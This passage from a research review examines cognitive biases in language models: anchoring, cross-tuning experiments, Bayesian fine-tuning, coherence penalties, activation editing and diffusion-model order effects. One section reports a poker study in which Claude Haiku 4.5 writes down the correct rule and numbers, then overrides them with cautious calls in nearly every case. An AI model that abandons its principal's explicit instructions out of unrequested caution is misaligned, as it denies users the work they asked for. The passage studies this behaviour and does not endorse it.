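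Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, had models haggle over second-hand goods. In some negotiations, they told the seller to open with a price above its target. They scored the buyer's result as 1 if it got its target price and 0 if it paid the highest price it should accept. When GPT-4o played both sides, the buyer's average score fell from −0.04 to −0.41 if the seller opened high. Warning the buyer about the tactic raised the score only to −0.35. When they kept the seller the same and changed the buyer, the reasoning models o1 and QwQ were less susceptible than conversational ones. Some of the effect might be sensible bargaining, though, because a buyer may reasonably take the opening price as a sign of how low the seller will go.

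Lou and Sun reached the opposite conclusion in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024). They found that strong models were consistently vulnerable to anchoring hints. Asking GPT-4 and GPT-4o to reason step by step, reflect on their answers or ignore the hint didn't help. Supplying hints from several angles, so that no single number dominated, did. Part of the conflict may come from differences in method. Lou and Sun prompted conversational models to reason, whereas Huang and colleagues tested models trained to reason. Lou and Sun's hardest questions also presented the hint as an expert's opinion, and moving towards an expert's estimate is often the right thing to do.

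Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, separated irrelevant anchors from informative ones by attributing the same numbers either to a random generator or to a reliable source. The high anchor was 1.5 times the true answer and the low one was the true answer divided by 1.5, so the two differed by a factor of 2.25. Jhang's index compares logarithms:

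index = [ln(estimate after high anchor) − ln(estimate after low anchor)] / [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)]

With random anchors, Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode off had an index of about 0.95. Its estimates after a high anchor were typically about 2.15 times those after a low one, which is close to copying the anchor. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had small indices. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b had an index of 0.04, so its estimates after high and low anchors typically differed by about 3%.

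This contrast may not be due to reasoning, because the models also differ in size, age and knowledge. In trial runs, Jhang found that GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash had memorized too many of the answers for a proper test. A model that can recall a river's length can answer without relying on the anchor, so better memory can look like better judgement. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one helped Qwen3-8B, cutting its index to 0.34, but harmed gpt-oss-120b, raising its index to 0.20.

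Kraishan's comparison is the best matched of these, since it includes models with the same weights and different amounts of reasoning. All seven models showed anchoring, and it didn't reliably decline with more reasoning. Telling the models to restate every number before answering took less compute and worked slightly better. It reduced anchoring on all five problems, although the average fall was only 0.015 from a score of 0.163 and wasn't quite statistically significant (p = .057).

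*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) traced how anchoring affects the choice between answer options in Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Within a model, high and low anchors acted through much the same internal connections. The small sets of connections that carried the effect transferred less reliably between a base model and its tuned version, in either direction. Post-training therefore seems to change how an anchor affects the answer, so pretraining alone does not fully explain a tuned model's anchoring, even if anchoring begins there.

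Of the errors in these comparisons, anchoring is the most likely to persist after training for reasoning. Its persistence would fit the claim that next-token prediction causes the error, but it would also fit models copying the error from human text. Neither explanation accounts for an anchoring index of 0.95 in one model and 0.04 in another.

### Overriding a correct calculation

A poker experiment can show where in the reasoning an error enters. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had models play Texas Hold'em and write down their chance of winning, the pot odds, the rule they were following and their choice at each decision. The pot odds are the number of chips a player must add to stay in, divided by the size of the pot after adding them. If it takes 10 chips to stay in and the pot holds 50, the pot odds are 10/60, or 0.167. A player with a 42% chance of winning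 gains 0.42 × 60 − 10, or about 15 chips on average, by staying in. The prompt told models to fold if their chance of winning was below the pot odds, to raise if it exceeded them by more than 0.05, and otherwise to call, which means staying in without raising.

Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this position in one hand. It wrote down 0.42 and 0.167 and restated the rule correctly, but then called when the rule required a raise, explaining that its hand was marginal. Such cases made up 33% of the errors that Wang could interpret. In another 38%, Haiku had misjudged its chance of winning, and the remaining 29% were close decisions.

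Haiku broke its stated rule in this way 218 times, and in 217 of them it was too cautious. Random errors would have gone in both directions. A shortage of computation doesn't explain the pattern either, because the numbers were already in the text and Haiku only had to compare them. By the standard set out earlier, this isn't bounded rationality.

Wang then added an instruction to apply the rule mechanically and without caveats. Haiku overrode the rule in 6.8% of decisions, down from 13.9%, so it could evidently follow the rule more often than it did by default. Nearly all the remaining overrides were still cautious.

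DeepSeek-Reasoner, a reasoning model, overrode the rule in only 3% of its decisions, compared with 11% for Haiku in the main test. These overrides accounted for only 8% of its interpretable errors, while more than half of its errors came from misjudging its chance of winning. It applied the rule more faithfully but was no better at estimating the rule's inputs. Gambles and management problems show the same difference. Reasoning models do well when only a calculation remains, and have less of an advantage when they must first judge an uncertain quantity.

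The comparison isn't matched, because the models come from different companies and Wang had to exclude the 38% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's answers that lacked the required labels. The rule also simplifies good poker. Calling with a 42% chance of winning against several opponents may be reasonable, in which case Haiku didn't follow its instructions but didn't choose badly either. Wang's measure depends only on whether the choice follows from what the model has just written, not on whether the rule is right.

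Both models learned to write by next-token prediction, so that objective alone can't explain why only one of them so often hedged until it had abandoned its own conclusion. Haiku could have learned the habit from raters who prefer cautious advice, from cautious example answers, or from the large amount of cautious advice in ordinary text. Finding out which would require training the same base model in different ways and seeing when the caution appears.

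## Experiments that change the training

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, finetuned the same base models in different ways and compared the resulting biases. They used OLMo-7B from the Allen Institute for AI and T5-11B from Google. The original developers had tuned OLMo on Tulu-2, a collection of conversations between users and an assistant, and T5 on Flan, which covers more than 1,000 language tasks with short answers. Itzhak and colleagues tuned each base model separately on each collection, a design they call cross-tuning. If biases come from the tuning data, OLMo and T5 should have similar biases after the same tuning, but if biases come from pretraining, the two versions of OLMo should have similar biases.

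### Swapping the tuning data

Chance affects training through the order of the examples and the starting values of new weights. Itzhak and colleagues therefore repeated each combination with three random seeds, which gave them 12 models. To save computing power, they cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 and used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged.

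They tested 32 biases, 30 of them with 1,000 cases each. Scores run from −1 to 1. As in Kraishan's study, a positive score means that a trigger shifts the answers in the same direction as people's.

Each model then has a list of 32 scores, which can be treated as a point in a space with 32 dimensions. One measure of how well a grouping fits these points is the silhouette score. For each model it is

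s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to the other models in its group and b the average distance to the models in the other group. An average near 1 means two tight, well-separated groups, and an average near 0 means that the grouping explains almost nothing.

| Grouping | Silhouette | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| By pretrained model | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 |
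| By tuning data | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| At random | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 |

Models that shared their pretraining had bias scores about 11% closer together than models that didn't, compared with only about 4% for models that shared tuning data. Only the grouping by pretrained model was statistically significant. When Itzhak and colleagues used the scores for individual scenarios instead of one average per bias, both groupings were significant, but the grouping by pretrained model still scored higher (0.066 against 0.034). They conclude that pretraining is the main source of the biases and that tuning makes smaller adjustments.

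They then checked this on six models that other groups had made by training all the weights of Llama2-7B or Mistral-7B on either Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, another collection of conversations. These models also grouped by pretraining.

A silhouette of 0.104 is still low. Much of the distance between models was unrelated to either grouping, and some of it was chance. The three versions of OLMo tuned on Tulu-2, which differed only in the random seed, scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 for status quo bias, the preference for leaving things as they are. Researchers who test only one released version of each model could easily mistake the effect of the seed for a property of the model.

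The averages over three seeds also show that different biases follow different parts of the training:

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Belief bias (valid arguments) | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Anchoring | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.07 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |
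| Preferring smaller, earlier rewards | 0.00 | −0.06 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

Belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, depends most clearly on the pretrained model. All six versions of OLMo scored below zero, and all six versions of T5 scored above zero. Loss aversion depends just as clearly on the tuning data. It was positive in all six models tuned on Tulu-2 and no higher than 0.01 in any of the six tuned on Flan. So the overall conclusion about pretraining doesn't hold for every bias, and loss aversion is one of the biases that matter most for choices between gambles.

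The framing result is uncertain because the large gap between OLMo and T5 does not appear in the original versions, whose developers trained all the weights. In those versions, OLMo scored 0.35 and T5 scored 0.44. Across all the biases, the original and new scores correlated at only 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. The shortcuts used to tune the new versions may have changed the biases.

### What "pretraining" includes

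The finding that pretraining matters most is not clear support for Puutio and Do, because pretraining includes a body of text and an architecture as well as an objective. OLMo and T5 differ in all three. Itzhak and colleagues varied the tuning data but did not change either model's pretraining, so they can't say which part of pretraining produced the difference. They suggest looking at the composition of the text and how developers filter and tokenize it.

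Llama 2 and Mistral are both transformers that read from left to right, and both learned by next-token prediction, yet their tuned versions still grouped by pretrained model. The shared objective can't explain this difference. The cause must be something else, such as the pretraining text, a detail of the network, or chance, which remains possible because each model comes from a single pretraining run.

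Grouping models by their differences can't settle the whole question, though. An error of exactly the same size in every model would add nothing to the distances between them, and the objective is supposed to cause that kind of error. The signs of the scores are more useful here. Average scores for framing and anchoring were positive in all four combinations of model and tuning data. The certainty effect, the bias closest to the Allais pattern, was zero or negative in OLMo and positive in T5, but scores varied too much between seeds for either result to be reliable. The tendency to prefer smaller, earlier rewards was close to zero nearly everywhere.

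T5 makes the comparison more informative because Google pretrained it to fill gaps in text rather than by plain next-token prediction. Raffel and colleagues, who introduced T5 in a 2020 paper, removed short stretches of text, put a marker in each gap and trained the model to write out what was missing. Given "The cat [gap 1] on the [gap 2] mat", it might have to produce "sat" for the first gap and "old" for the second. T5 can use the words on both sides of each gap, whereas OLMo predicts from only the words that came before.

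T5 made these errors even though its original pretraining method was to fill in missing words, not plain next-token prediction. The original tuned version scored higher than OLMo on both framing and anchoring (0.33 against 0.06 for anchoring). This counts against the narrow claim that the errors require plain next-token prediction in pretraining, but not decisively. T5 still predicts the missing words one token at a time, and instruction tuning then trains it to predict answers the same way. Google also released versions of T5 with some further training on ordinary text continuation, and if the tuned models started from one of those, they had more training in next-token prediction than the original method implies. A defender of Puutio and Do could argue instead that any training on predicting human text produces the errors. But then the order in which a model predicts tokens would no longer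 matter, and the claim would be hard to distinguish from the explanation based on human text. Testing the two explanations separately requires models whose developers changed only the corpus or only the objective.

### Errors that appear during tuning

An earlier paper by some of the same researchers seems to contradict the cross-tuning result. In *Instructed to Bias* (2024), Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models often showed biases that were weak or absent in the models they came from. The scores for OLMo and T5 before and after their original tuning show how large the change can be:

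| Bias | OLMo before | OLMo after | T5 before | T5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias (valid arguments) | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias (invalid arguments) | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

Only one of the six scores, T5's 0.09 for the certainty effect, differed significantly from zero before tuning, but all six did afterwards. Taken at face value, this counts against the idea that next-token prediction gives every model a tendency that later training masks, since the tendency should be at least as visible in the base model.

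But a score near zero can mean either that a model resists the trigger or that it hardly responds to the question. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, the base version of OLMo got 28.6% right and the base version of T5 got 23.0%. Guessing gets 25%, so these models can barely answer multiple-choice questions and can't show much bias on them.

Suppose pretraining gives a model a bias that would score 0.5 if the model always responded to the content of the question, but the base model answers at random 90% of the time. Its measured score is 0.05. If tuning cuts random answers to 20%, the score rises to 0.40, even if nothing in the tuning data favours the bias. The bias would appear during tuning, as *Instructed to Bias* reports, and its direction would depend on the pretrained model, as cross-tuning suggests. Itzhak and colleagues draw a similar distinction between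 the latent bias a model acquires in pretraining and the observed bias in its answers.

Tuning must do more than reveal existing leanings, because OLMo became loss averse after tuning on one set of instructions and slightly the opposite after tuning on another. Some biases seem to come from the tuning data themselves. Both sets were used for instruction tuning, so the experiment doesn't show what preference tuning or reinforcement learning would do.

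The same caution applies to Song and colleagues' finding that ten Llama models violated transitivity only after tuning. They presented each pair of gambles in both orders and pooled the choices, so a base model that always picked the first gamble would pass their tests as easily as one that picked at random.

Their 11 violations are also milder than the word "intransitive" implies. Song and colleagues used two probabilistic versions of the axiom. The first requires that if a model chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it also chooses A over C at least half the time. Only one of the 11 violations was of this kind. The other ten broke a stricter rule, which treats each answer as coming from a complete ranking that the model draws at random. That rule requires

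P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

Suppose a model chooses A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time. At least 80% of its rankings must then put A above B and B above C, so it should choose A over C at least 80% of the time. If it chooses A over C only 60% of the time, the left side is 1.2 and the model breaks the rule. Its most likely answers still form the ranking A, B, C, so at temperature 0 no trader could use the money pump on it. A model can break the stricter rule only if some of its choices are fairly firm, which is another reason to expect violations from tuned models first.

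### Teaching models to update by Bayes' rule

Training can also remove errors, and the best demonstration uses next-token prediction. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) had models recommend flights to a simulated customer. In each of five rounds, the model picked one of three flights and then learned which one the customer wanted. The flights differed in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. For each feature, a customer could have no preference, or a strong or weak preference in either direction. This gives 624 possible customers, excluding the one with no preferences at all.

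The ideal assistant begins by treating all 624 as equally likely and uses Bayes' rule after each round:

P(customer | choices so far) ∝ P(latest choice | customer) · P(customer | earlier choices)

If the customer chooses a direct flight for 750 dollars over one with two stops for 100, the assistant can rule out that the customer cares only about a low price. The customer might still want a short flight or few stops, and a later choice may show which. By the last round, this assistant correctly predicted the customer's choice 81% of the time.

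Without this training, the eight models that Qiu and colleagues tested got between 37% and 58% right in the last round, compared with 33% for guessing. Most hardly improved after the first round. According to Google Research's summary of the work, *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, models tend to fall back on simple rules such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. Neither asking them to reason step by step nor extending the conversation to 30 rounds helped much. Base models did no better, so instruction tuning hadn't caused the poor results.

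Qiu and colleagues then tuned three models on two sets of example conversations. In one set, the assistant was an "oracle" that always recommended the flight the customer wanted. In the other, the assistant made the same recommendations as the ideal Bayesian assistant, including its wrong guesses.

| Accuracy in the last round | Untrained | Oracle examples | Bayesian examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
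| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

Tuning on the Bayesian examples closed 89% of the gap between Gemma and the ideal assistant, 86% of the gap for Llama and 70% for Qwen. As Qiu and colleagues point out, this tuning is still next-token prediction, so a model trained on that objective can learn nearly ideal updating from text that demonstrates it. They also tried direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and got similar results. At this stage of training, changing the examples therefore had a much larger effect than changing the objective.

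Models trained on the Bayesian assistant, which makes mistakes, did better than models trained on the oracle, which is always right. The reason may be that the oracle's answers are noisy when examples are limited. Suppose the conversation so far makes the first flight 60% likely to be the right one and the second 40%. The oracle recommends the first in six out of ten such conversations and the second in the other four, so the model has to work out the odds from the mixture. The Bayesian assistant makes the same recommendation every time. With unlimited examples its advantage should disappear, because a model that minimised its log loss on the oracle's answers would give each flight the probability that Bayes' rule gives it. If this explanation is right, the oracle-trained models fell short because they hadn't fully minimised the loss, much as in the cipher experiments.

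The improvement carried over to variants of the flight task, to hotel recommendations and to web shopping with real products, where an ideal Bayesian assistant would be hard to program. But all of these tasks involve working out a customer's tastes from past choices. They don't test whether a model reverses its choice between gambles when the wording changes, and a model can update its beliefs perfectly and still violate the independence axiom.

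Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, examined the internals of the tuned models. The Gemma version tuned on Bayesian examples made the same recommendation as the ideal assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the oracle version and about chance for the model without fine-tuning. The Bayesian version also made better mistakes. When it was wrong, it gave the ideal assistant's second choice an average probability of 52% and the worst flight only 17%.

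A simple statistical readout could recover beliefs about the customer from the middle layers of both tuned models. To see whether the models used those beliefs, Tsvilodub and colleagues inserted the internal pattern for a different customer and checked whether the recommendation changed when it should and not otherwise. The Bayesian version scored 77% on this test and the oracle version 52%, where 50% is chance. They also fed each model's recovered beliefs into the exact formula for expected utility. This raised the Bayesian version's agreement with the ideal assistant by only 2 percentage points but the oracle version's by 9, so the oracle version had learned more about the customer than its recommendations reflected.

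The same readout found no sign of the relevant beliefs in their untrained model, so tuning seems to have added something new, at least on this task. That is hard to reconcile with the view they link their results to, that tuning mostly changes how a model expresses what it already encodes. A failure that disappears after tuning may therefore reflect a missing skill rather than a hidden bias.

### Penalising incoherent answers

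Bayesian teaching needs an ideal assistant to imitate. Andrews proposes penalties that need no examples of good answers, because a program can calculate them from the model's own replies. A developer could then train on a combined objective such as

total loss = log loss + λ · penalty

where λ sets how heavily incoherence counts.

His simplest penalty is the largest sure profit a bettor could make from the model's stated probabilities, per dollar of total stakes. For the forecaster who gives both rain and no rain a 60% chance, the bettor bets against both outcomes, with total stakes of 50 cents on each bet, and gains 10 cents whether or not it rains. The penalty is therefore 0.1, and it falls to zero only when the probabilities are coherent.

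Another penalty applies to spending decisions. Suppose a shopper has 10 dollars. She buys four apples and two oranges when apples cost 2 dollars and oranges cost 1, and two apples and four oranges when the prices are reversed. Each time, she could have bought the other basket for 8 dollars, so she appears to prefer each basket to the other. The contradiction disappears if we count a basket as rejected only when it cost less than 80% of what she spent. The penalty is the remaining 0.2.

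A third penalty applies when the model divides money between investments that pay off in different circumstances. It is zero if one set of beliefs and one utility function fit all the choices. The penalty relies on a theorem that assumes the chooser doesn't seek risk, so it could penalise a risk-seeker whose choices are consistent.

Andrews trains no model with these penalties, so their benefit is unknown. The first version of the paper, from February 2026, presents them mainly as a training method, while the August version gives at least as much weight to evaluation. The August version also corrects a flaw, which is that the spending penalty can be zero for inconsistent choices when two baskets cost exactly the same. Andrews proves that drawing the prices at random avoids this.

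The spending penalty may have little left to correct on easy problems. Chen and colleagues' results for GPT-3.5 correspond to average penalties below 0.003, though with only two goods at a time. A model could also reach a penalty of zero without weighing its options. If it always spent half its budget on each good, whatever the goods were, its choices would fit a utility function perfectly. Andrews wants the penalties used alongside other training signals.

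There is some evidence that training of this general kind works. Andrews cites Kim and colleagues, who reduced one form of inconsistency in models' predictions by training on a measure of it. He also cites Chandak and colleagues, who rewarded models for accurate forecasts and found that the models' probabilities also became more coherent, though coherence was not part of the reward. Both results concern beliefs, and there is much less evidence on preferences. Neither result shows that log loss caused the incoherence, since such training could help whether the errors came from the objective, human text or earlier tuning.

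### Editing activations instead of weights

Researchers can also change a model's behaviour without training it. *CogBias* reports an experiment on Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B that altered their activations, the numbers that pass between a network's layers while it processes a prompt. The researchers wrote pairs of prompts that differed in whether they encouraged or discouraged a mental shortcut. The average difference between the resulting activations gave them a direction v, and they subtracted a multiple of it while the model was answering:

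h′ = h − α·v

Here h is the original activation and α is the strength of the edit. The share of biased answers fell by 26 to 32% at the best settings. Llama's performance on 25 other benchmarks hardly changed, but Qwen's fell by 19 percentage points when the edit targeted judgement biases such as anchoring.

The edits change behaviour, but it is less clear that they act on a representation of the bias, because the learned directions did only 1.6% better than random ones at reducing it. A direction learned from one family of biases also worked about as well on the others. Perhaps almost any edit of the right size disrupts the model's usual answer.

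Even a precise edit would provide little evidence of where a bias came from, because subtracting a direction from the finished network would work the same way whether it formed during pretraining, instruction tuning or preference tuning. The directions in Llama and Qwen were almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.01 on a scale where 1 means identical, but two networks can store the same bias in different coordinates. To find out when a direction formed, researchers would have to look for it in the base model and after each stage of tuning, but *CogBias* tested only tuned models.

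## Separating objective, data and architecture

The cross-tuning experiment traced most biases to pretraining but couldn't separate the effects of the text, the network and the objective. Finding out which one causes an error requires changing it while keeping the other two fixed. No one seems to have done this for choices between gambles, but a few experiments have come close on related problems, and their methods could be combined to test it.

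### A model trained only on arithmetic

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024), in *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, changed the training text. They trained a small language model, Arithmetic-GPT, only on a million equations. The text contained no words, and so no human opinions about gambles. A typical equation was 30\*0.79-261\*0.83=-192.93, which has the same form as the expected value of a gamble. The model is an ordinary left-to-right transformer with about 10 million weights, and it learned by next-token prediction.

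Zhu and colleagues then froze the weights and gave the model pairs of gambles written as arithmetic. They recorded the model's internal values for each gamble and for the difference between the two, then used a regression on those values to predict the share of people who had chosen each gamble. The largest dataset covered about 13,000 problems. To guard against overfitting, they fitted the regression on 90% of the problems and tested it on the rest, repeating this ten times.

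| Source of the internal values | Variation in human choices explained |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic with realistic numbers | 57.7% |
| Arithmetic with uniform numbers | 56.4% |
| Either kind of arithmetic, with correct answers removed | 38.5% |
| The same network before training | 33.1% |
| Llama 3 70B, reading the gambles as text | 54.0% |

A network trained directly on the human choices reached 62.3%, so the arithmetic model came fairly close to the best result that could be expected. But part of its fit came from the regression, which could use 960 internal values per problem and explained a third of the variation even with an untrained network.

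In the "realistic" equations, probabilities clustered near 0 and 1, like the probability phrases people use in English. Small amounts were common and large ones rare, like debits from British bank accounts. These distributions improved the fit by only about one percentage point over uniform numbers, whereas learning correct arithmetic improved it by 18 or 19. The distributions had more effect on the shape of the model's internal scale. When Zhu and colleagues compressed the values for each probability to a single number, the model trained on realistic numbers had the most human-like curve. It fits the weighting formula w(p) from the comparison of reasoning models with γ at 0.58, compared with the usual human estimate of 0.61 for gains. On the model's curve, a 10% chance counts as 19% and a 90% chance as 68%.

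Such a curve can produce the Allais pattern. Set u(0) to 0 and u(1m) to 1. Option A is then worth 1, and B is worth

w(0.89) + w(0.10)·u(5m) ≈ 0.67 + 0.19·u(5m)

so the chooser takes A if u(5m) is below about 1.73. In the second choice, C is worth w(0.11) and D is worth w(0.10)·u(5m), so the chooser takes D if u(5m) is above about 1.04. Anyone whose u(5m) falls between those limits picks A and D. Without the distortion, both limits are 1.1 and the gap closes. The utility curve that Zhu and colleagues fitted to the same model puts u(5m) at 1.97, however, so a chooser with both curves would take B and D, which is consistent.

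These results weaken the idea that models can acquire human-like distortions only by copying people's choices or opinions. Training on correct sums with a realistic mix of numbers may be enough to produce them, although that mix comes from human life. The results don't show that next-token prediction is responsible, because every version of the model had the same objective and the same kind of network. Zhu and colleagues name both as factors to study in later work.

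Arithmetic-GPT also made no choices itself; they came from the regression, which was fitted to human choices. A distorted internal scale doesn't have to lead to distorted choices. The version with the most human-like scale was also more accurate at arithmetic. It gave the correct answer an average probability of 98% on realistic equations and 94% on uniform ones, compared with 93% and 83% for the version trained on uniform numbers. If asked for the gamble with the higher expected value, it might well answer correctly.

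### Filling in masked text

Diffusion language models change the objective. The best-known example is LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model that Nie, Zhu and colleagues trained from scratch (*Large Language Diffusion Models*, 2025). For each training text, a program picks a masking rate between 0 and 1 and hides that share of the tokens at random. The model predicts the hidden tokens from the remaining tokens on either side. To write an answer, it starts from a row of masks and fills them in over several steps. Nie and colleagues report that LLaDA is competitive with Meta's Llama 3 8B, so it can be compared with a next-token model of similar size and ability.

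There appears to be no published test of a diffusion language model on Allais problems, framing or anchoring. The closest evidence concerns the "reversal curse", an error that researchers have attributed to next-token prediction. A model that has learned "A's parent is B" often can't say who B's child is. Next-token prediction seems to explain this, since the sentence trains the model to predict B from A but never A from B. A model that fills in masked tokens using the text on both sides should do better, and LLaDA, a diffusion model that works this way, beat GPT-4o at completing poems in reverse.

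LLaDA still has the problem, though. *DiffER* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) continued its pretraining on statements about parents and children that always named the child first. Afterwards, LLaDA answered 92% of questions of the form "Who is A's parent?" correctly, but only 47% of "Who is B's child?" and 25% of "Whose parent is B?". It also answered only 24% of "Whose child is A?", which asks for the same name as the first question, so part of the failure is due to wording, not direction. Adding reversed statements for some of the families, along with other changes to the training, raised accuracy on "Who is B's child?" only from 47% to 50%.

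Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, found that even where diffusion models do better, the masked objective only partly explains why. Hiding A in "A is B" trains the model to recover A when B is on its right. The reversed question puts B on the left, and the objective alone doesn't explain why the model can still recover A. They attribute this to the network storing the link between A and B separately from their positions.

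They tested this with one-layer networks trained on each pair of symbols in only one order. On reversed pairs, the masked model was right 34 to 56% of the time, depending on the length of the sequence, and the next-token model was never right. Then they changed how the masked model encodes position. With sequences of ten symbols, its accuracy on reversed pairs was 12% with one encoding, 43% with the standard one and nearly 100% with a third. The objective and the data were the same in all three cases, so testing only one encoding would have led to a large overestimate or underestimate of the objective's effect.

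Training text can also produce what looks like an effect of the objective. Next-token models rely heavily on recent text, and researchers have often attributed this to the way they are trained. In *Masks Can Be Distracting*, Piskorz, Pinneri and colleagues (2025) placed a block of ten useful examples of a task at different positions among 40 irrelevant ones. The diffusion models LLaDA and Dream did best when the useful examples came right before the question, just as next-token models did. When the question moved, the best position for the examples moved with it.

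One reason may be that neighbouring words are the most informative. *Understanding and Accelerating the Training of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares models that learn text from left to right, in one fixed scrambled order, and in orders that keep changing. Left-to-right training worked far better than the other two. A single scrambled order should be much easier to learn than many, so the difficulty more likely comes from separating each word from its neighbours.

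Two more things complicate any test of LLaDA on gambles. First, *Lost in Diffusion* (2026) reports that LLaDA in practice writes mostly from left to right, with reversals of only a token or two, because the easiest token to fill in is usually the next one. Its written reasoning may therefore resemble a next-token model's more than its training suggests. Second, a diffusion model can leave the answer blank until it has filled in the working, even when the answer must appear first. In *Thinking Out of Order* (2026), next-token models became much less accurate when they had to state the answer before the reasoning, but masked diffusion models didn't. If a diffusion model made fewer errors on gambles in this answer-first format, the reason could be the extra computation rather than anything it had learned from the objective. Asking for a single token and no reasoning would remove this advantage.

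Researchers could already run such a test on the base versions of LLaDA and Llama 3 8B. The two models learned from different text, so a difference in their errors would be hard to interpret. But if they made the same errors in the same direction, that would count against the left-to-right objective as the cause. Dream is less useful here because its developers started from the weights of Qwen2.5, a next-token model.

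### Where order effects come from

Conversational models often change their choice when the two gambles swap places, so the causes of order effects matter to the dispute. The architecture may be one cause. In most language models, each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, a restriction called a causal mask. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved that in a network built only from layers with this mask, the first token's influence grows with depth until it displaces that of every other token.

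An example with three tokens shows why. Suppose that at each layer, every token becomes an equal average of itself and the tokens before it. After one layer, the first token makes up all of itself, half of the second token and a third of the third. The next layer averages these mixtures, so the first token's share of the third rises to 61%, and after three layers it reaches 79%, regardless of what the tokens mean.

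Wu and colleagues also trained small networks to find a matching item in a list of eight, with the match equally likely in every position. The trained networks still favoured early positions, and deeper networks favoured them more. Encodings that give nearby tokens more weight reduced the bias. When the training data always put the match first or last, some networks became worst at the middle of the list, a pattern that large language models show with long documents.

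In *Lost in the Middle*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) give more weight to the data, arguing that models adapt to what their training requires them to retrieve. They trained GPT-2 and Llama networks from scratch on lists of 64 words. Networks that had to recall the last few words recalled the end of the list best. Those that had to recall the whole list started their recall with the first words. GPT-2 networks trained on both tasks were worst at recalling the middle.

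The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. Better recall of recent items follows from a task that asks for recent items. The preference for early items appeared when the task treated every position alike, so the task can't be the whole cause. Salvatore and colleagues gave the same task to two other kinds of network. A recurrent network, which reads in order and carries a running summary forward, strongly favoured early words, but T5, which can look in both directions as it reads the list, didn't. This suggests that processing a list in order causes the preference, with or without a causal mask, and that the mechanism Wu and colleagues describe is one way this can happen. LLaDA's accuracy shows no strong advantage for early examples, which is consistent with this explanation.

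State-space models such as Mamba resemble the recurrent network in carrying a summary forward instead of looking back at every token. The recurrent result therefore suggests, though only indirectly, that they may also favour early items. In the path-finding experiments described earlier, Mamba failed in the same way as transformers, so attention is unlikely to be the cause of that failure.

None of these experiments involved a choice between two gambles, and a bias that appears across 64 words may be negligible across two short options. *Maya a1* (2026) uses a method that would suit gambles. It studies a model that scores the options without generating text. The correct option appears in each position equally often in the training data, so any order effect must come from the model. The study also tests the model on identical options, where any preference can only be for a position.

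### Eight versions of one small model

A decisive experiment would train eight versions of the same small model, one for each combination of two objectives, two bodies of text and two kinds of attention. All eight are needed because Jeon and colleagues' results show that the effect of an objective can depend on a detail of the network, and changing one factor at a time would not measure that dependence.

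One objective would be the usual next-token log loss. The other would average the log loss over every order of prediction:

Any-order loss = average over orders σ of −Σ log p(x_σ(t) | x_σ(1), …, x_σ(t−1))

where an order σ is a sequence in which the model predicts the tokens of a line. Averaging over all orders is mathematically equivalent to the masked objective, as Xue, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Order GPT as Masked Diffusion Model*, explain. They trained the same GPT-2-sized network on the same text with each loss. The any-order version only needed extra information about which position to predict next. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) also varies the order of prediction while keeping the data and the basic network fixed, but its diffusion models attend in both directions, so the attention changes along with the objective.

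In theory, left-to-right and any-order prediction have the same ideal solution, because the probability of a line is the same in whatever order one multiplies its parts: p(x₁)·p(x₂ | x₁) = p(x₂)·p(x₁ | x₂). A perfect left-to-right predictor and a perfect any-order predictor of the same text would therefore make identical choices. Any difference between trained models must come from incomplete learning, and it should shrink with more training. Xue and colleagues found that the any-order version learned more slowly at first, so experimenters should compare models once they predict equally well, not after the same number of training steps.

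Both bodies of text would contain the same questions about gambles. In one, people would supply the answers, and the dataset of 13,000 problems that Zhu and colleagues used would be a good start. In the other, a program would answer every question by maximising expected utility, with utility set to the square root of the amount of money. The program should use one utility function, because a mixture of consistent choosers can produce the Allais pattern without anyone making an error. It should also make random errors about as often as people do, and more often when the options have similar expected utilities. The numbers should have the same distribution in both texts, because training on realistic numbers affected Arithmetic-GPT's internal scale.

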